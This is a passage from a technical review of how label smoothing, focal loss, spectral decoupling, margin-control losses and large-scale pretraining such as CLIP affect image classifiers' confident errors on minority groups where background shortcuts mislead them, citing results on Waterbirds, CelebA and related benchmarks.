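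Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove a more general result for focal loss. When the loss is at its minimum, the class the model rates most probable is always the right choice given the data, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, focal loss would lead to the same predictions as cross-entropy. The probabilities are wrong, however, and the top one is always too low when it is above 0.5. The paper also gives a formula that recovers the true probabilities. Applied to the background-only classifier, it would turn 0.76 back into 0.984 and restore the confident error.

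With limited data, a penalty could still change which features a network learns. Pereyra and colleagues found small gains in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, test error fell from 7.04% with dropout alone to 6.89% when they added label smoothing, and to 6.77% when they added the entropy penalty instead. CIFAR-10 has no labelled shortcut, so these results don't show whether accuracy improved on minority-group images.

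### Label smoothing and the ranking of errors

Label smoothing can worsen the ranking of predictions, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks that differed only in the amount of smoothing. They used ImageNet and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the networks answered every image, but the smoothed networks soon did worse than the ordinary ones as they abstained more. When at most 1% errors were allowed on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could answer almost no images. In one street scene, an ordinary network and a smoothed one both labelled part of a sidewalk as road, but the ordinary network was much less certain.

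Their explanation comes from the gradients. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a push that lowers the largest logit by an amount proportional to

ε × (probability that the prediction is right − 1/K).

The penalty pushes confidence down most strongly on predictions that are almost certainly right. On predictions that are almost certainly wrong, its effect is close to zero with 1,000 classes, and with two classes it pushes confidence up, so correct answers lose more confidence than errors do.

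This argument is about training images, and a network that has memorized its minority training images classifies them correctly. The argument applies to new minority images only if the pattern carries over to them. Xia and colleagues tested how far it carries over to unfamiliar data by mixing 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and keeping the most confident 10% of predictions.

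| Training | Error rate on accepted photographs | Sketches accepted | Error rate on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

With more smoothing, the network accepted more sketches and got more of them wrong. The network fits both sketches and minority-group images poorly, but a sketch lacks the usual color and texture, whereas a forest behind a waterbird is evidence for the wrong class. The result is a reason to expect label smoothing to worsen the ranking on minority groups, but the experiment didn't measure that effect.

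After training, the researchers undid most of the damage by subtracting the mean from each image's logits, dividing the results by their overall size, and using the largest value as the confidence score. This can't work on Waterbirds or CelebA because each has only two classes. Two centered logits are always equal and opposite, so after the division every image would get the same score.

### Altered backgrounds

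An experiment by Han and colleagues comes closest to testing all three penalties on shortcuts. They trained ResNet50 networks on the nine broad ImageNet classes that Xiao and colleagues used for their background swaps, then tested the networks on a "hard set" of edited images. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column shows the share of wrong answers a user would accept if they set the confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the right ones.

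| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.5% | 6.3% | 56.9% |
| Label smoothing | 82.6% | 9.9% | 51.9% |
| Entropy penalty | 81.2% | 11.2% | 57.1% |
| Focal loss | 81.4% | 2.1% | 56.3% |
| Dynamic regularization | 82.0% | 1.3% | 47.1% |

Focal loss brought confidence much closer to accuracy but hardly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, as we would expect if it mainly shrinks the logits. Label smoothing improved the separation here, which seems to conflict with the ImageNet results. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained with stronger image distortions, and label smoothing and standard training then both let through 53% of the wrong answers. The researchers chose each penalty's strength based on accuracy on validation images, which may be why the entropy penalty made calibration worse.

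The hard set also represents a minority group poorly. It mixes images of objects on random backgrounds, images of objects on no background, and images with the object removed. A network that relies on the background counts as correct on the last kind.

Dynamic regularization, Han and colleagues' own method, selects a fixed share of each training batch, the images with the highest loss, and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on them instead of fitting their labels. It gave the best separation in the table. On Waterbirds, however, the images with the highest loss early in training would largely be the minority images, the only ones from which the network can learn to rely on the bird rather than the background. The method might then make the network's errors less confident but keep it from ever learning to correct them.

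Neither of these experiments reports confidence by group. There also seem to be no direct measurements of confidence on minority-group errors for label smoothing, the entropy penalty or focal loss. Jones and colleagues' plots of signed confidence would be easy to repeat for networks trained with each loss. For now, the argument that these penalties reduce confident minority-group errors rests on their effect on logits in general.

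### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation*, propose a penalty on large logits that is meant to change which features a network learns. They reason that a network can lower the loss on an image either by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident in the old feature also raises the network's confidence on all the other images with that feature, so the penalty favors learning a new one.

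The derivation uses the same linearized network as their starvation theorem. Let aᵢ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class of training image i, which is also the size of that image's gradient. With weight decay of strength λ, the log-odds at the minimum of the training loss are

mᵢ = (1/λ) × Σₖ (U S² Uᵀ)ᵢₖ aₖ,

where S contains the strengths of the features and U records how much of each feature every image contains. The matrix U S² Uᵀ measures what two images have in common, and strong features count most. Two landbirds in a forest share a strong feature, so fitting one of them raises the log-odds of the other and reduces its gradient. This is the coupling that lets a strong feature starve a weak one.

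Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a squared penalty on the logits:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σ mᵢ².

In terms of the weights, this penalizes each feature in proportion to its squared strength. The same calculation then produces a factor S⁻² that cancels S²:

mᵢ = (1/λ) × Σₖ (U S² S⁻² Uᵀ)ᵢₖ aₖ = aᵢ/λ.

The log-odds of each image now depend only on its own gradient. Since aᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)), every image must satisfy the same equation, m(1 + exp(m)) = 1/λ, so all of them have the same log-odds. For λ = 0.01, the log-odds are 3.4, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.97.

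Spectral decoupling also makes the network's response to a feature independent of the feature's strength. In the two-image illustration of starvation, strengthening the first feature under weight decay increased the network's response to it from 7 to 23 times the response to the second feature, but with spectral decoupling the ratio stays at 7.

The cancellation works only if the network has enough weights to assign arbitrary log-odds to each training image. Such a network could equalize the log-odds by memorizing the minority images, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the network will recognize new waterbirds in forests.

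### What happened on Colored MNIST and CelebA

Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary that uses both coordinates on the two crescents, where weight decay and dropout had failed. It also made image classifiers more accurate on images with small distortions designed to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on these distorted images rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 93%.

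Colored MNIST is the most informative test because it includes a measurement of confidence. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of the labels. Color matches 85% of the training labels on average but only 10% of the test labels.

When only the misleading colors were available, the spectrally decoupled network was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the standard network, so it had learned the shortcut too. But its average entropy was 0.41, compared with 0.00 for the standard network. If the entropy is in natural logarithms and similar for every image, 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of 0.86, which is almost exactly right for an 85% match rate.

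With the digits back in place, the standard network classified 23.9% of the images correctly and the decoupled one 67.2%. Shrinking the standard network's logits could not have produced this improvement, so the decoupled network must have given shape more influence relative to color. This reduced its accuracy on data like its training data to 70.0%, below the 85% available from color alone.

This evidence has two limits. First, the researchers tuned the penalty on the test environment, as they did for the competing methods, so they describe the results as a probe. (The best setting switched the penalty on at about the step where ordinary overfitting began, so it may be possible to find that setting without test data.) Second, the entropy figures come from images with no digit, which are more like a photo of a bird feeder without a hummingbird than one of a waterbird in a forest.

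On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Group DRO reached 87.78% on the worst group.

The CelebA network used a different version of the penalty, which pulled each class's logits towards a separate target, with a separate strength, rather than pulling all logits towards zero. The researchers tuned both targets and both strengths for worst-group accuracy. They chose targets of 0.44 for non-blond images and 2.5 for blond ones. A positive logit means "blond", so the penalty pulled even the non-blond images slightly towards "blond".

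With the chosen strengths, the loss is lowest at a logit of −1.5 for a non-blond image and 4.0 for a blond one. The midpoint is well inside the "blond" side, so part of the improvement on blond men may come from the network predicting "blond" more readily, which has little to do with separating hair color from gender. These values also suggest that the remaining errors were less confident. If the network gave an image of a blond man the same logit as a typical non-blond training image, it would misclassify him with a confidence of about 0.82. This figure is calculated from the loss, because the paper reports only accuracy for CelebA.

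### Margin-control losses

Puli and colleagues retested spectral decoupling as one of four "margin-control" losses, which are meant to give the true class the same log-odds on every training image. Each loss decreases as these log-odds rise to a certain value, then increases if they rise further.

- Spectral decoupling adds λm² to the cross-entropy.
- Marg-log adds λ log(1 + m²), which grows more slowly for large logits.
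- σ-damp replaces m in the cross-entropy by m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss is lowest at m = 1.28T.
- σ-stitch is ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen value u and its mirror image after that.

With two classes, label smoothing and the entropy penalty are also margin-control losses by this definition, though the comparison doesn't include them. Focal loss is not, because it always decreases as the margin grows. Its exponential tail leads gradient descent to the maximum-margin solution, which favors a large shortcut.

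In the linear perception task, where standard training stays below chance when the correlation is reversed, the margin-control losses reached about 100% accuracy within 5,000 epochs. They also reached 100% with a two-layer network that had more weights than training examples, a case that the theorem on uniform margins doesn't cover.

The gains were smaller on photographs. The table shows worst-group accuracy for pretrained ResNet50 networks, averaged over two runs. The researchers chose the settings using group labels in the validation set for the first two columns of results and only class labels for the last two.

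| Training | CelebA, group labels | Waterbirds, group labels | CelebA, class labels | Waterbirds, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 70.8% | 57.5% | 69.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 80.5% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| Marg-log | 82.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% | 78.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 75.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% |

Spectral decoupling did nearly as well on CelebA as in the original paper, but its advantage over standard training shrank from 43 points to 9. Most of the original advantage came from comparing the method with a poorly tuned standard network. The 9-point advantage is itself uncertain, because the standard network's result had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across the two runs. The 10-point gain on Waterbirds is more reliable.

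Margin-control losses need less tuning than standard training. Across eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay on CelebA, every margin-control loss stayed above 70%, while standard training exceeded 60% with only two combinations.

All four losses again had class-specific settings. Puli and colleagues explain that if every image had the same limit, a network might fit the common class first and then predict it for everything. The precaution is sensible, but it makes it unclear how much of the gain comes from uniform margins and how much from favoring the rare class. A standard network with an equally well-tuned class adjustment would be a fairer comparison.

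They also dispute why spectral decoupling works. The starvation theorem assumes that training examples are nearly orthogonal, but in the linear perception task, any two examples with the same label and shortcut overlap heavily. The cancellation fails there too, because the task has fewer weights than examples. Spectral decoupling still solves the task, which favors the explanation based on uniform margins. In networks with enough weights for the cancellation, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because decoupled images all end up with the same log-odds, which is a uniform margin.

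The photograph experiments measured accuracy but not the classifier's confidence in its remaining errors. With the penalty strength those experiments used (λ = 0.1) and a target of zero for both classes, spectral decoupling keeps the log-odds for training images at about 1.2, a confidence of 0.76. Errors with a confidence of 0.99 should therefore be rare in any group. But the classifier could still be more confident in its remaining errors than in many of its correct answers. Abstaining on low-confidence images would then fail for blond men, as it did under standard training.

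## Whether large-scale pretraining helps

Unlike penalties on confidence, pretraining acts before a network learns the task, by shaping its features on millions or billions of other images. This might reduce confident minority-group errors for two reasons. First, a pretrained network can already recognize birds, so it doesn't have to learn them from scratch while the background accounts for most of the gradient. Second, a large, varied collection of images includes ducks on lawns and sparrows by ponds, which weakens the correlation between the type of bird and the background.

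Pretraining may not help, however. Web photographs contain shortcuts too, since most photographs of ducks show them on water. And if the network then trains on Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird type in 95% of training images, it can still learn to weight the background heavily, however good its bird features are.

Pretraining can remove many errors without making the remaining ones any less confident. Suppose it raises the core term in the running example from 1 to 7 for birds in plain view, but leaves it at 1 for birds that are small or half hidden. With a shortcut term of 6, the log-odds for a clearly visible waterbird in a forest rise from −5 to +1, and the classifier gets it right. The log-odds for a half-hidden one stay at −5, and the classifier still misclassifies it with a confidence of 0.993.

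### CLIP without further training

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on over 400 million images and their captions. One encoder turns an image into a vector v, another turns a text into a vector u, and training increases the dot product of v and u when the image and text belong together. A user can then classify a photograph "zero-shot" (without any training on the task) by comparing it with texts such as "a waterbird" and "a landbird".

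CLIP turns dot products into probabilities with a softmax, after multiplying them by a constant β, as You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, explain. With two classes this gives

log-odds = β × (v·u₁ − v·u₀).

All the vectors have length 1, so the log-odds can't grow without limit as they do in standard training, but they can still be large. If β is 100, a difference of 0.05 between the dot products gives log-odds of 5 and a confidence of 0.993. If β is 20, the predicted class is the same but the confidence is 0.73. Zero-shot confidence therefore depends partly on β, a constant unrelated to the bird classification task.

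The table shows zero-shot accuracy on each Waterbirds group. The first row is from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), and the others are from *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), which tested four CLIP models with different image encoders.

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
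|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, 2022 test | 99.1% | 90.5% | 70.1% | 88.3% |
| CLIP, encoder A | 88.5% | 34.6% | 59.0% | 94.4% |
| CLIP, encoder B | 95.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 86.0% |
| CLIP, encoder C | 95.3% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
| CLIP, encoder D | 96.3% | 71.7% | 41.3% | 68.9% |

None of these models trained on Waterbirds, so their sensitivity to the background must come from pretraining. A mismatched background lowered accuracy by 9 to 54 points on landbirds and 18 to 35 points on waterbirds. The worst group also varies by encoder. Averaged over the two backgrounds, encoder A favors "waterbird" and does worst on landbirds on water, while encoder D favors "landbird" and does worst on waterbirds on land. These preferences may depend on the wording of the texts, so a single worst-group figure for CLIP is a poor measure of the background's effect. The gap between the two backgrounds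 for the same kind of bird is a better measure.

Two of the groups in the table have accuracy below 50%, and CLIP can do even worse. On UrbanCars, a two-class set of synthetic car images, three CLIP models correctly classified 80–84% of images with the usual surroundings but only 33–36% when the background changed. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on spiders and crabs and found that it recognized only about 42% of spiders on a beach. If signed confidence is roughly symmetric, Jones and colleagues' proposition predicts that abstaining on images the model is unsure about lowers accuracy for groups below 50%.

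CLIP responds to the object in such images, but the background has more influence on its prediction. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's image vectors into 50 concepts and deleted those that corresponded to backgrounds, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6% without retraining. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) works on the weights instead. It uses a language model to rate 4,096 directions in CLIP's last four layers by how closely they relate to backgrounds or locations, then switches off the ones with high ratings. On CelebA, the shortcut is in the face itself, and *SegDebias* (2025) notes that CLIP often relies on gendered features such as the eyes or nose to predict hair color.

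CLIP relies on some of the same shortcuts in ImageNet as ordinary classifiers. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the background regions that networks associate with loggerhead turtles. CLIP's accuracy on these turtles fell by 54 points, compared with 74 for a ResNet50 and 31 for a network with CLIP's architecture but ordinary training. One class is too little evidence to judge which kind of training is better. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models across many classes and found that they tend to have trouble with the same ones. The correlation between two models' class-by-class shortcut gaps was 0.69 on average. The members of an ensemble may therefore share many errors even if they were pretrained differently.

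### A linear classifier on frozen features

Many users freeze the image encoder and train a linear classifier on its output instead of comparing images with texts. The classifier can use any information in that output, including information about the background.

In two-dimensional plots by You and colleagues, CLIP's features for Waterbirds images separated by background and not by bird, both in the original model and after standard training on Waterbirds. Such plots show the most prominent differences and can hide others. Retraining the last layer greatly improved worst-group accuracy, so the features did contain information about the bird. *HSFM* (2026) likewise assumes that the fault often lies in the decision rule rather than in missing features.

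*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) gives stronger evidence that pretraining supplies the core feature. Its method first trains CLIP or SigLIP2 (a newer encoder of the same kind) to produce features that don't change with the background, and then fits the bird task. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when the background matched the bird in every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks, which started from random weights, had hardly encoded the core feature when the match was perfect.

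Adding an ordinary linear classifier, though, can make CLIP rely more on shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* trained a linear layer on ImageNet on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, and robustness to shortcuts dropped significantly. Since the encoder didn't change, the new layer must have given the shortcuts more weight.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, traced this to single components of CLIP's features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each image's features as a sum of at most 64 of 30,000 components. They then estimated how much setting one component to zero would reduce the similarity between an image and a class name. To find failures, they took images from other classes that scored about as high for a class name as its real members, and looked for components that contributed far more than usual.

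This turned up 76 cases of words with two meanings ("crane" matches both the bird and the machine), 78 involving compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 in which CLIP responded to text in the image, and 57 shortcuts. The researchers then measured how well different classifiers ranked real members of a class above these misleading images. CLIP with class names was more robust to shortcuts than linear classifiers trained on its image features, but much worse on ambiguous words and text in images. Class names contain no information about which backgrounds were common in ImageNet, but the labelled examples used to train a linear classifier show which kind of crane is meant.

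Longer class descriptions raised the ranking score (AUC) by 0.135 for failures caused by words with two meanings, but didn't change it for failures caused by shortcuts. CLIP's advantage on shortcuts may be partly due to how the test was built, because 50 of its shortcuts came from Neuhaus and colleagues' search for features that mislead ImageNet classifiers.

Dreyer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the frozen features of a CLIP model for skin images. The classifier learned to associate a red hue with harmless lesions. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Adding random amounts of the red component to the features during training reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from about 21 points to 5. So the features contained enough other evidence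 to detect most melanomas, but the first classifier relied too heavily on color.

### Fine-tuned networks

Fine-tuning continues the training of the whole network on the new task. Starting from pretrained weights clearly helps compared with random weights. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy far more on Waterbirds than on CelebA. But it doesn't remove the problem. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 69.1% and 57.6% for a baseline ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned.

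Larger pretrained networks do better only under some conditions. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned image and text networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. Among networks that fitted every training example, increasing the size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points when the classes were suitably balanced. With no balancing or the wrong kind, larger networks did no better or did worse. Even with the best balancing, a large pretrained image network reached a worst-group accuracy of only 81.1% on Waterbirds and 74.1% on CelebA.

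Pretraining doesn't stop the logits from growing during fine-tuning either. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network until the training loss was roughly 10⁻⁴ on Waterbirds and 10⁻³ on CelebA, which correspond to typical confidences of 0.9999 and 0.999 on the training images. They report accuracy, so we don't know how confident the networks were in their errors on new images, but the log-odds had grown large enough for confident errors to occur easily.

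Gourabathina and colleagues' own method uses the probabilities directly. They set aside a fifth of the training images and give each one a weight of

exp(γ × (1 − probability of the true class)),

where γ is a constant. With two classes, the largest weights go to the most confident errors. If γ is 5, an image with log-odds of −5 counts about 140 times as much as one with log-odds of 7. The researchers find the few directions in feature space along which the heavily weighted images vary most, and train a small correction to the logits that uses only those directions.

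| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 84.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |

The method used no group labels, even to choose its settings. A version that could change the entire last layer reached only 82.0% on the worst Waterbirds group. The results suggest that the probabilities pick out useful images and that the errors have something in common. The results are only indirect evidence of confident errors, because an unsure error also gets more weight than a confident right answer. The researchers warn that their correction can't recover a feature that the pretrained network doesn't encode.

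### Does the pretraining data matter?

We can compare pretraining datasets using Neuhaus and colleagues' Spurious ImageNet, a set of photographs that show a class's shortcut without its object. The score is again an AUC, which here measures how well a classifier ranks real examples of the class above the shortcut photographs. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

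| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Pretraining on more classes improved every score, but then fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet reversed part of the gain. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) similarly reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it less robust to changes in the type of image.

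Pretraining on more images alone helped less consistently. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained as a CLIP model on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, scored 0.858 or 0.879 after fine-tuning, depending on image resolution, both below the 0.910 for ImageNet-21k. A ResNet50 scored 0.851 with ImageNet alone and 0.850 with a billion Instagram images added, although the training recipes differed.

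Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps because the dataset has separate classes for some of the shortcuts, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Training on feeders labelled as something other than "hummingbird" limits how strongly a feeder can count as evidence for a hummingbird. After fine-tuning, scores for flagpoles, bakeries and a few other classes could still be as low as 0.5, which is chance.

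The same dataset provides a little direct evidence about confidence. The network that mistook handwriting for a quill was a ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k pretraining. Neuhaus and colleagues plotted its three highest probabilities for every photograph and describe its predictions as "slightly less confident" when the quill was missing. That small drop was enough for a high score. The network did worse on the class "puck", which it predicted for every ice-hockey photograph without a puck, probably because pucks in the training images are too small to see. Despite its pretraining, the network had apparently never learned to recognize the puck itself.

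### Does CLIP only look robust?

Spurious ImageNet contains only photographs that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers misclassified. A network trained differently has different shortcuts, so it has an advantage on this test. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that most robustness benchmarks similarly target the shortcuts of ImageNet models, and so may make CLIP look more robust than it is.

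Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal, a set of unedited animal photographs grouped by whether the background is common for the animal or plausible but unusual. Zaigrajew and colleagues give a polar bear on grass as an example of an unusual background. CLIP models did considerably worse on the unusual backgrounds, whatever their architecture and pretraining data, while the same backgrounds had little effect on ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that CLIP's training objective adds no robustness of its own, though they found that larger models and cleaner data helped.

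CounterAnimal may have the opposite bias. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), its split into easy and hard images depends on CLIP's accuracy, so it should be harder for CLIP than for other models. Together, the two kinds of benchmark show that CLIP and ImageNet models have partly different shortcuts, but they don't show that either has fewer.

The drop on CounterAnimal may also have other causes, since the two sets contain different photographs, with animals in different poses and sizes. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't explain the whole gap. Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap it explains. They hid one region of an image at a time from CLIP and recorded how much the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions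 that caused the largest falls lay mainly outside the animal.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% of the errors on the easy images and 7.3% on the hard ones, and most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. As a share of all images, background-driven errors rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, which accounts for about a tenth of the gap in error rates. This is probably an underestimate. If a spotted coat makes "jaguar" and "cheetah" about equally likely and a grassy plain leads CLIP to choose "cheetah", the coat still contributes most of the similarity to "cheetah", so the method attributes the error to the animal rather than the background.

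Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR by using an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. They tested 18 encoders, including the recent SigLIP2. The last two columns below are calculated from their error rates, and the final one covers versions of the images with the object resized.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven errors per 100 images | Same, object rescaled |
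|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 7.3 | 29.8 |
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | OpenAI | 57.6% | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| ViT-bigG | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| ViT-H, higher resolution | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| SigLIP2, ViT-SO | WebLI | 63.3% | 9.3 | 26.7 |

Better encoders made far fewer errors overall, but not always fewer background-driven errors. SigLIP2 was 15 points more accurate than OpenAI's smallest model but made more background-driven errors. The generated images have no control for editing artifacts, so the comparison between encoders is more reliable than the absolute rates of these errors.

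Changing the object's size roughly tripled or quadrupled the number of background-driven errors in every row. A smaller object gives the encoder less to recognize, so the core term shrinks while the background's contribution stays the same or grows. The same happens with the half-hidden birds in the running example, where pretraining helps least and the log-odds for the wrong class can stay large. Agarwal and colleagues report accuracy and the causes of errors but not probabilities, so their results show where these errors occur but not how confident the classifiers are when they make them.
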